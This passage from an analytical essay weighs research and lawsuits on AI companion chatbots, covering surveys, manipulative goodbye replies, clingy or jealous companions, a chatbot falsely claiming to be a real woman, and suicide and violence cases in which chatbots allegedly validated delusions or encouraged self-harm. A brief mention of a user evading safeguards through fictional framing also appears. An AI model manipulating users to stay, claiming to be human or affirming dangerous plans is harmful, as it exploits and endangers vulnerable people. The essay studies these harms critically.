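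All nine differences were statistically significant. The same paper reports them relative to the comparison groups, which makes them sound far larger. Expressions of loneliness, for example, were 63% to 106% higher. A small absolute change in something rare can be a large relative one, as with the children sent to the principal for fighting.

The comparison groups rule out several other explanations. If Reddit as a whole had become gloomier, the film and animal fans would have too. If people who like new technology tend to become lonely, the ChatGPT and Alexa users should have changed as much as the Replika users. Subtracting each group's starting level also removes stable differences between groups, much as the within-person game studies remove stable differences between people.

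Comparing the groups can't rule out that something else happened to the Replika users at about the time they took up the app. For example, a man whose wife has just died may download Replika and write sadder posts over the following year that he would have written anyway. This is a serious possibility, because people interviewed for the study often turned to companions in periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. Folk and Dunn's result about break-ups is some evidence against it, but their participants were ordinary adults, few of whom would have been devoted enough to post about "my Replika". The university calls the study one of the first causal examinations of the subject, but Yuan and colleagues write that it cannot establish "true causality".

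Two further problems arise because the "after" period starts with the user's first post or comment in a Replika forum. That may be months after they started using the app. It also means that nobody could have posted in those forums during the year before. If the researchers included the forum posts in their analysis, some of the rise in emotional language could come from joining a place where people discuss loneliness and relationships.

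Replika's abrupt removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023 also complicates the Aalto team's findings. Pang and colleagues describe users grieving as if for a human partner while forum moderators posted suicide hotlines. The Aalto team searched posts from January 2023 onwards, so for some users the year after includes February 2023. Part of the measured distress may therefore come from losing a chatbot partner rather than from having one.

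Replika users can choose their type of relationship with the chatbot, and Scientific American reports that they have to pay for some types, such as partner or spouse. The study's sample surely includes many romantic users, since two of the forums were called ReplikaLovers and ILoveMyReplika. But the researchers didn't separate romantic users from those who treated the chatbot as a friend, so we can't tell from the study which group's posts changed more.

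### What users say they gain

Interviews cover romance much more directly. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were 18 to 25, and most of them also shared key moments from their chats. Participants said the relationship improved their well-being, eased symptoms of mental illness and taught them social skills. Some had become clearer about what they wanted from a human partner and more willing to wait for someone who would treat them well. Participants also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit, and said it left them less interested in dating people. Four made remarks suggesting that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife.

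The 18 people whom Yuan's team interviewed, not all of them romantic users, were similarly divided. One man whose girlfriend had died made a celebrity character his new girlfriend because the character's positive outlook reminded him of the woman he had lost. Another user prepared for an awkward conversation with a friend by practising with a character who resembled her. A third had stopped seeing the need for friends, saying "I feel like Replika is enough for me." This user had tried to put human company first but usually ended up chatting with Replika in bed.

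These accounts show that benefits and harms both occur, sometimes in the same person, but not how common either is, because people select themselves into such studies. Suppose a chatbot helps 20 of every 100 users and harms 10, and that 80% of those it helps but only 30% of those it harms are still using it a year later. A study of current users would include 16 people it had helped and 3 it had harmed, a ratio of more than five to one when the true ratio is two to one. A sample drawn from a support group for people trying to quit would be skewed toward harm instead.

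Where researchers recruit also affects their findings. Chen and Hiniker found participants through Reddit, Discord, the Chinese platform RedNote and people's public posts about their relationships. These people may be unusually devoted, and having defended the relationship in public could make them reluctant to admit that it hurts them. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, which makes the sample more balanced than Pang's, where every participant was still in a relationship. Forums also draw people in distress, who have more reason to post than casual users do.

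Pang's team proposes an "AI amplifier effect", in which the chatbot intensifies the user's existing emotional state, so that someone who is recovering gains confidence while someone who is withdrawing from people withdraws further. If this is right, large gains and losses could cancel out, producing the small average effects that surveys find. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require measuring people's emotional state before the relationship began. The nearest existing test is Stanford's finding that companionship use was no worse for people with few confidants. That doesn't support the idea, although having few confidants isn't the same as being in a bad emotional state.

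### How the effects compare with those of violent games

*Living with AI Companions* is the chatbot study most like the long-term studies of violent games. The team surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. They tested whether earlier chatbot use predicted later well-being, adjusting for earlier well-being as game researchers adjust for earlier aggression.

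The direct association between earlier use and later well-being was −0.03 or −0.04, depending on the measure of use, and wasn't statistically significant. Earlier use also had a significant indirect association with later well-being, of −0.02 or −0.03, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used chatbots heavily at the follow-up had lower well-being. The coefficient b in the game studies normally includes both associations, so it is comparable to their sum, about −0.05 or −0.06.

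| Study | People | Effect size towards harm | Adjusted for the outcome at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent games: Prescott and colleagues | over 17,000 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Violent games: Drummond and colleagues | about 21,000 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Companionship use: Zhang and colleagues | 1,131 | 0.05 to 0.12 | No |
| Session length: Liu and colleagues | 404 | 0.06 | No |
| Earlier chatbot use: *Living with AI Companions* | 439 | 0.05 to 0.06 | Yes |

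The effects for chatbots and games are similar in size, so the same standard should apply to both. Drummond's team treats effects below 0.10 as too small to support a hypothesis, and by that threshold most of the chatbot effects are also too small. But the chatbot figures are much less certain. The estimate in the last row comes from 439 people and probably has a margin of error of around 0.07 in either direction, so the true effect could be zero or twice as large.

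The chatbot studies also have weaker controls than the game studies. Game researchers have pooled more than twenty follow-up studies that adjust for earlier aggression, and in some of them parents or teachers rated the players' behaviour. The chatbot surveys rely almost entirely on what users say about themselves. In *Living with AI Companions*, the evidence for displacement comes from a follow-up survey that measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time. Someone who became depressed during the year might see their friends less and chat more, which would produce the same result. Drop-out is a problem in both fields. The chatbot study lost 63% of its participants, and those with higher well-being and heavier use were less likely to return. The Czech study of games lost a similar share.

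In both fields, the results also vary with the measure used. This pattern became visible in the games research only after dozens of follow-up studies, and the chatbot research has only a few.

Romantic chatbot use still has no equivalent of the long-term game studies. The Brigham Young survey covered romantic chatbots, but participants answered it only once. *Living with AI Companions* followed people for a year, but of the 331 still using chatbots at the end, only about 12 (3.6%) described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner.

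## How companion apps behave in recorded conversations

Surveys measure how users fare, but not what chatbots write to them. To study how chatbots behave, researchers have held test conversations with them, read users' chat logs and examined what happens when a company alters a chatbot that people love.

### Saying goodbye

Many users say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat logs, and more often in longer conversations. An app can use a goodbye as a cue to try to keep the user from leaving.

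Researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, act as a user on six popular companion apps. After four exchanges of small talk, they sent a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out" and judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative. They did this 200 times per app. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

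The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the figure to 31%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but a model wrote the user's side of the small talk. The most common manipulative reply was some version of "You're leaving already?", which is less strange when the user leaves after only four messages. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters, some of which may be clingy because their creators wrote them that way. The researchers say they don't know whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or emerges from training.

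The researchers then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the real apps | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
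|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint (grabbing the user's arm) | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

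According to the abstract, manipulative farewells raised engagement "by up to 14×", but that figure refers to the number of messages. The hook kept people for another 82 seconds, and anyone who hears that there is one more thing will probably wait to find out what it is. The increase in time is a large effect (d = 1.02), more than six times the disputed effect of violent games, but the outcome is minor.

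Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and many wrote back out of politeness.

The table also shows that the hook was both the most effective tactic and the one people minded least. Needy and forceful replies made people want to quit the app, but the hook did not, so cancellations are unlikely to discourage companies from using it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't need an established relationship. The team didn't measure whether months of such replies make people use an app more or leave them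 worse off.

### Holding on to a partner

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) looks at longer relationships. It covers the same 16 young adults whose accounts of benefit and harm appear in the previous section, but concentrates on what the chatbots wrote.

The chatbots built intimacy partly by suggesting closer relationships. One woman's chatbot ended an essay by thanking "my human partner", and when she asked what that meant, it asked whether she was willing. They became a couple. The chatbots also often agreed with users and pretended to live in their world. When another woman sent her companion a photo from a trip, it recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant where it claimed to have eaten with colleagues. She found the restaurant and felt less alone, even though she knew the story was invented.

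Some companions then acted needy, which made it harder for users to leave. A student told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking about its worries. Other companions demanded repeated declarations of love, turned ordinary conversations sexual after the user had objected, or sent jealous notifications while the user was visiting her boyfriend. One woman's companion "blocked" her whenever they argued. She used up her free daily messages winning it back and then had to pay for more. In the most extreme case, a Character.AI character threatened suicide when a woman wanted to break up with it.

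Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to build and maintain relationships. The paywall fits this definition well, because the company earns money from the argument. But their broader conclusion, that companies design these systems to keep users, goes beyond the evidence. Six of the 16 participants had relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a possessive man from a book. In their other paper on the same group, Chen and Hiniker describe a DeepSeek chatbot that turned a woman down for three or four days and told her to love someone in the real world. It agreed to a relationship only after she told it how much the refusals hurt.

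App interfaces are better evidence of what companies intend, because a pop-up appears only if a developer builds it. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, researchers recorded themselves using five companion apps and noted 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information. HiWaifu showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters every time the user closed a chat. Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games.

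Seven of Chen and Hiniker's participants had broken up with their companion at some point, and five of them went back. Those who explained why they returned mostly mentioned loneliness, not anything the chatbot had written as they left. However, one Replika user said its farewell made her "second-guess everything" when she was about to delete the app. Participants chose which parts of their chats to share, and the researchers didn't measure how common each behaviour was, so a typical user may encounter few of these behaviours.

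### Looking for dependence in chat logs

The 114 donated chats that Nguyen and colleagues analysed cover more people. The team classified only what users wrote, so the study shows how people rely on the apps but not what the apps do to encourage it. The classification covers 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm to the user, to a particular relationship or to the user's wider social life. Three to five people labelled each chat, and the team kept only labels that a majority supported. It counted distress as harm only when the chat showed a link to the chatbot.

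Many of the 14 behaviours are ordinary. Two of them, telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a real companion, made up 62% of all instances. The first includes, for example, a user writing that their parents' fighting has been hard on them. More worrying behaviours were rare. Five users indicated that the chatbot had reduced their need for other people, and one kept returning compulsively. Emotional dependence appeared in 16 of the 114 chats.

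The table shows how often the five most common behaviours coincided with harm. The last column divides the second number by the first.

| Behaviour | Instances | Times it coincided with harm | Per 100 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the chatbot judge one's feelings or decisions | 87 | 20 | 23 |
| Emotional dependence | 178 | 25 | 14 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 21 | 10 |
| Treating it as a real companion | 457 | 27 | 6 |
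| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 26 | 4 |

Instances of emotional dependence coincided with harm more than three times as often as instances of people sharing their private lives. The comparison is partly circular because "dependency" is also on the list of harms, and it was the harm that most often accompanied emotional dependence, with 11 occurrences. All the observed harm came from 12 people, and the researchers don't claim that dependence caused it.

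Seven of those 12 people had no romantic or flirtatious exchanges with the chatbot, judging by the team's summaries. They mostly used it as an adviser, therapist or confidant. One man told a Replika character that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked his name. He was heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening. His distress counted as harm, but it came from a careless reply rather than an attempt to keep him engaged.

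Nguyen's team also tested whether three language models with publicly available weights could detect the 14 behaviours. It scored them with F1, which combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. For 12 of the behaviours, the best set-up passed the team's thresholds for F1 (0.70) and overall accuracy. The models found no cases of the other two, needing other people less and returning compulsively. These are among the clearest signs of displacement and problematic use, but the chats contained only six examples of them.

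The test conditions were also much easier than real use. One in five test messages showed the behaviour in question, whereas emotional dependence appears in only 1.4% of all the users' messages. The best detector for it had an F1 of 0.784. Suppose it found 78.4% of the real cases and 78.4% of its flags were correct. It must then have wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the other test messages. Across all 12,726 messages, that would give

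correct flags ≈ 0.784 × 178 ≈ 140

false flags ≈ 0.054 × 12,548 ≈ 680

so only about 17% of the flags would be correct. The real figure could be higher, because the team made the test harder by including many messages that showed one of the other behaviours. If all the false flags fell on messages of that kind, about 55% would be correct. That might be good enough to prompt a gentle question about how the user is doing, but not to cut someone off. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend that companies respond to recurring patterns, not single messages, and demand stronger evidence for more intrusive measures.

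### When a company changes the partner

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning users. Chatbots that had taken part in it now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before February restore the old version.

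*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, but people were also posting far more, so the share rose less steeply, from 0.13% to 0.65%. The researchers read 100 of the posts their software labelled as sad. In 60 of them, users linked the sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 of those 60, they described losing it altogether.

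Some of the reaction was ordinary consumer anger, since mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321. The removal very probably caused the shift in mood, because the researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023. However, people who post on such forums are unusually attached, and the data end in February, too early to show how long the grief lasted.

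The researchers also ran an experiment that suggests users can grieve over a changed companion even without the loss of sex. They asked 320 users of companion apps, most of whom regarded their companion as a friend, to imagine an update. Some imagined that their companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time with it. These users rated the mourning they expected to feel at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 among users who imagined no change. An option to restore the old companion reduced the rating to 39. These ratings measure imagined grief, which may differ from real grief.

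In 2026 some of Chen and Hiniker's participants described similar losses. One woman argued with her Claude companion whenever Anthropic tightened its safety restrictions, and another lost part of a long conversation with DeepSeek and kept checking in vain whether it had come back. A ChatGPT user said it felt "really bad" when his companion mentioned that it was an AI. A measure meant to protect users can therefore hurt those who are already attached, especially if it is introduced suddenly. Their grief doesn't show that the relationship had been good for them.

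### Which behaviours need romance

A few of these behaviours, such as accusing a user of infidelity, competing with her boyfriend or proposing marriage, make sense only in a romance. Unwanted sexual advances don't require a romantic relationship, but Chen and Hiniker's participants encountered them in such relationships, and one companion defended its advances by saying the relationship had "already reached that stage".

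Most of the other tactics would work just as well in a friendship. The hook worked on people who had known Jessie for five minutes. A friend can also flatter, sulk, ask endless follow-up questions or claim to be lonely, and an app can charge for messages during any quarrel. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that people are also drawn into long sessions by unlimited topics and the ability to run several chats at once, neither of which depends on a relationship.

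Romance could still make the shared tactics more effective. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed with Jessie, but it might affect someone who has told a chatbot "I love you" every night for a year. In an exploratory analysis of a small survey, De Freitas and colleagues found that Replika users in romantic relationships felt closer to their chatbots than those in friendships did. Researchers could test whether romance matters by sending the same needy farewell to long-term users in each group and comparing how long they stay.

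## Suicide, self-harm and violence cases

Death is the most serious harm attributed to chatbots. Since 2023, several families have blamed a chatbot for a relative's suicide, and investigators have found that long chatbot conversations preceded a number of killings. These cases often include a record of what the chatbot wrote to one person over weeks or months, which few trials or surveys have. The record can show how a chatbot came to encourage someone to die, but case reports can't show how often that happens.

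Families have blamed romance with the chatbot, replies that encouraged self-harm, and the chatbot's failure to respond properly to someone in crisis. The last two can happen without any romance, for example while a chatbot is helping with homework, so a case supports restricting simulated romance only if the romance itself contributed to the harm.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had formed an intense romantic and sexual attachment to a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and that the company had marketed an untested product without adequate safeguards. In their last conversations, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, the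 character allegedly asked him to come home to it as soon as possible and called him "my love".

A character in a love story might write that last message to anyone who had been away. It was dangerous here because a suicidal boy could read "home" as death, and nothing interrupted the story to check what he meant. Garcia's claim therefore combines all three alleged causes: that the romance created the attachment, that the last message worked as encouragement, and that the crisis response failed. Nobody can tell from the conversations whether a character who was only his friend would have had the same effect.

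Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the claims proceed (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by*, 2025). A court ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the allegations are true, so the judge did not decide what caused the death.

Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and other families' cases without admitting liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). KEYT reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Because Garcia's suit was settled, no jury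 weighed the evidence in the best-known case about a chatbot romance.

Later the same month, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character.AI, arguing that its new limits on open-ended chats for minors applied only to users who reported being under 18. In August the law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) filed a suit alleging addiction, self-harm and sexual exploitation. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October and began looking for a buyer. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, so a trial over Character.AI's romantic characters is now less likely.

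### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By November he was telling it about suicidal thoughts, and he died the following April. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, offered to help with a suicide note, presented itself as the one who understood him best and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

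The parents don't allege a romance. They blame encouragement and a failed crisis response, made worse by his growing dependence on a general assistant.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had found information elsewhere and had bypassed the safeguards by pretending to build a fictional character. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats without enough context.

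Much of both accounts could be true. A transcript can contain a hundred referrals to a helpline and also a few replies that talk a boy out of telling his mother, and the number of referrals is weak evidence of what those replies did. His earlier suicidal thoughts are a better argument about cause, because they make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but they also made the quality of its replies matter more. If he did get past the safeguards by claiming to write fiction, the weakness was in how ChatGPT handled fiction about suicide, and a ban on erotic roleplay wouldn't have fixed that.

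### The other suits against OpenAI

At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a local news site. Not all of them concern deaths. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists the main allegations as reinforcing delusions, endorsing suicidal thoughts, giving information about self-harm and contributing to psychological decline, and does not include romance among them.

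One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026 after discussing nihilism, suffering and death with ChatGPT. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*). Those words could come up as often in a harmless conversation about Aristotle, so a court will have to look at what ChatGPT wrote about suffering and death. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026).

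States have also sued, Florida in June 2026 and eight others in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The states also cite the chatbot's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. A state can generally win a deception case without proving that a product killed any particular person, so a victory for the states might not settle whether the chatbot caused any deaths.

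### When the chatbot claimed to be real

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot run by Meta. It repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He had begun having episodes of confusion, and his family couldn't talk him out of going there. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train and died three days later.

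He wasn't suicidal, so this case involves neither encouragement of self-harm nor a missed crisis. Romance gave him a reason to travel, but he would have had nobody to visit if he had understood that Billie was software. The chatbot's false claim to be real seems more important than the flirting. A rule against claiming to be human would have covered this case, as well as non-romantic deception such as a chatbot posing as a long-lost cousin.

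Romance, delusion and encouragement are hard to separate in several other deaths. The table gives accounts from relatives, lawsuits and the press. Courts have not established what caused any of these deaths.

| Person who died | Chatbot | Romance or attachment | What the chatbot is said to have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man in his thirties, 2023 | A character on Chai | It wrote that they would live together in paradise | Encouraged his belief that his death could help save the planet |
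| Girl of 13 in Colorado, 2023 | Several Character.AI characters | Sexual conversations, often started by the characters | Failed to protect her when she confided suicidal thoughts to a different character |
| Man of 35 with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, 2025 | ChatGPT | Attachment to "Juliet", whom he believed OpenAI had killed | Began its safety responses only when police were on their way |
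| Zane Shamblin, 23, in 2025 | ChatGPT | None alleged as a main cause | Wrote approvingly of his plan in his last hours |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 36, in 2025 | Google's Gemini | He believed that it was his sentient wife | Convinced him that he was on a secret mission to free her |

The Colorado case is useful because the girl confided mainly in a character from a video game, while the sexual conversations took place with other characters. If that account is right, a ban on sexual roleplay with minors would have removed one serious harm but would not have changed the failed crisis response.

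Romance seems to have mattered more in Gavalas's case, since his alleged mission made sense only because he believed he had a wife to rescue. But people with psychosis also form delusions about spies, gods and their relatives, and a chatbot can agree with those just as readily.

### Violence towards other people

The case of Jaswant Singh Chail most clearly combines romance with violence. On Christmas Day 2021, aged 19, he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with a Replika companion called Sarai. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and called his plan wise. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

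Sarai probably made the plan seem more reasonable to Chail, but didn't give him the idea. He had already applied for jobs that would have brought him near the royal family, and he was psychotic by the time of the attack. Any chatbot that agrees with whatever its user proposes could also have approved the plan, though the romance may have made Sarai's approval matter more to him.

Most later killings linked to chatbots have not involved romance. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had told ChatGPT that she was spying on him and trying to poison him, and ChatGPT had told him his fears were justified. The case has led to a state suit and a federal suit, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal one (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). A state psychologist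 testified that a Maine man who killed his wife in February 2025 had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed that she had become part machine.

Other cases involve the alleged or feared use of a chatbot to prepare for violence. The man accused of the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 had consulted ChatGPT about the attack, and a victim's widow sued OpenAI a year later. A woman in California sued because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, and a judge ordered that his account stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

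A few cases involve violent fiction. An 18-year-old in Wales who killed his mother in October 2025 had asked DeepSeek's chatbot about weapons, and it answered after he claimed to be writing a book about serial killers. In August 2026 prosecutors in Massachusetts charged a teenager with murdering his mother and brother, and investigators found he had asked ChatGPT for fantasy stories about killing his family. OpenAI banned a user over posts containing scenarios of gun violence months before that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

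Someone planning a murder has an obvious reason to write about it, so these stories are better evidence of intent than of cause. The same reasoning applies to romance, since lonely people may seek out chatbot partners. Anyone who treats the romance as a cause but the violent stories as a symptom should have a reason for treating them differently.

### Why lawsuits over violent games failed

Families of shooting victims had earlier made similar arguments about games. In December 1997 Michael Carneal, aged 14, shot dead three students at a school in Kentucky. Their parents sued the makers of several violent games and a film, and the operators of pornographic websites, arguing that this material had desensitised him and led him to kill. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. It held that the companies couldn't reasonably have foreseen the murders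 and so had no legal duty to prevent them. It also held that the ideas and images in a game are not a "product" that can be defective in the way a ladder can. The same year, a federal judge in Colorado dismissed a suit over the Columbine school shooting on similar grounds.

The chatbot suits have got further, partly because chatbots respond to individuals. The makers of Carneal's games sold the same software to everyone and knew nothing about him, whereas the Raines allege that OpenAI's system flagged their son's messages. Plaintiffs can also point to particular replies, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, calls the messages in the Raine, Shamblin and Soelberg cases striking. The judge in Garcia's case let her claims about the app's design proceed as product claims, but distinguished the design from the ideas in the conversations.

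This difference concerns what a company could know and do, and it would apply equally to chatbots that play lovers, tutor students or narrate battles. It doesn't show which medium is more dangerous, because the court in *James* did not find that games were harmless and the Garcia settlement did not establish that a chatbot caused a death.

### How many deaths to expect anyway

Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot every week and that it has no effect on suicide. The official US rate, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has recently been about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, the number of users who would die by suicide in a year is

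100,000,000 × 14 / 100,000 = 14,000

or about 270 a week. Nearly all of them would have used the chatbot in their last week or so, simply because they used it every week. Some would have told it about their despair. Relatives would find the conversations, and a few of the conversations would probably contain terrible replies.

If the chatbot raised the suicide rate by 5%, 14,700 users would die instead of 14,000, and nobody could identify the extra 700 by reading transcripts. If it lowered the rate by 5%, 13,300 would die. Most of the 700 people it saved would not know it, and relatives of those who died could still file dozens of lawsuits. The court cases are compatible with either effect.

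The expected number depends on who the users are. American teenagers have a lower suicide rate than adults, for instance, so 14 per 100,000 would be too high for an app used mostly by 15-year-olds. The number of lawsuits is an even poorer guide, because some families never get into the account, and a family can sue only if it discovers the conversations and finds a lawyer.

This arithmetic means that a list of individual cases cannot show that chatbots are driving up the number of deaths. It is not a defence to a particular claim, however. If a chatbot urged a suicidal boy to hide his plans from his mother, that reply was dangerous whatever the national suicide rate.

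### A million conversations a week

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

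That number doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. In US government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so many people in danger will use any service of this size. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week. Even if all those deaths occurred among the 1.2 million, more than 850 people would show signs of suicidal planning for every one who died that week. A company can't treat each of these conversations as an imminent death, but it can improve the replies, and small improvements would reach a great many people.

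The estimates would be more useful for judging attachment if OpenAI had published how many people were in both groups. If attachment and suicidal planning were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

800,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.0015 = 1,800 people

An overlap of 100,000 would show a strong association, but not which came first. The company's term "attachment" also covers friendship and reliance, so romance would have to be counted separately.

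OpenAI's figures also come from automated detection of rare events. Nguyen and colleagues' chat data showed that false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when the behaviour is rare, and OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. The true figure could be well above or below 0.15%.

### Students who credited Replika

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. Thirty of them (about 3%) said, without being asked directly, that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students surveyed were lonelier than typical students, and many used Replika as both a friend and a therapist.

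The survey result is also case evidence. The survey had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass without a chatbot's help. Like interviews with current users, it missed anyone who had quit or died. Lawsuits have the opposite selection problem, because they begin with a death and leave out anyone a chatbot helped. The number of students who credited Replika therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the number of families who blame a chatbot.

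The 30 students' accounts show that claims of benefit can be as specific and sincere as claims of harm. They also complicate the case for a blanket ban on companion chatbots, since some of the students might have had nobody else to talk to at the time. The study doesn't show whether romance was part of the help, so a ban on sexual roleplay that still allowed friendship might not have made them any worse off.

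### What a case-control study would need

Suicide is too rare for a trial to settle the question. Epidemiologists study rare outcomes with case-control studies. They start with people who had the outcome (the cases), find similar people from the same population who didn't (the controls), and compare what the two groups were exposed to beforehand.

The usual result is an odds ratio. If a of the cases had romantic chats and b did not, while c of the controls had them and d did not, then

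odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d)

An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and for a rare outcome a ratio of 2 means roughly twice the risk. The hypothetical study below shows how odds ratios can mislead.

| | People who died | Of these, had romantic chats | Controls | Of these, had romantic chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lonely beforehand | 200 | 32 (16%) | 50 | 8 (16%) |
| Not very lonely | 300 | 8 (2.7%) | 450 | 12 (2.7%) |
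| Everyone | 500 | 40 (8%) | 500 | 20 (4%) |

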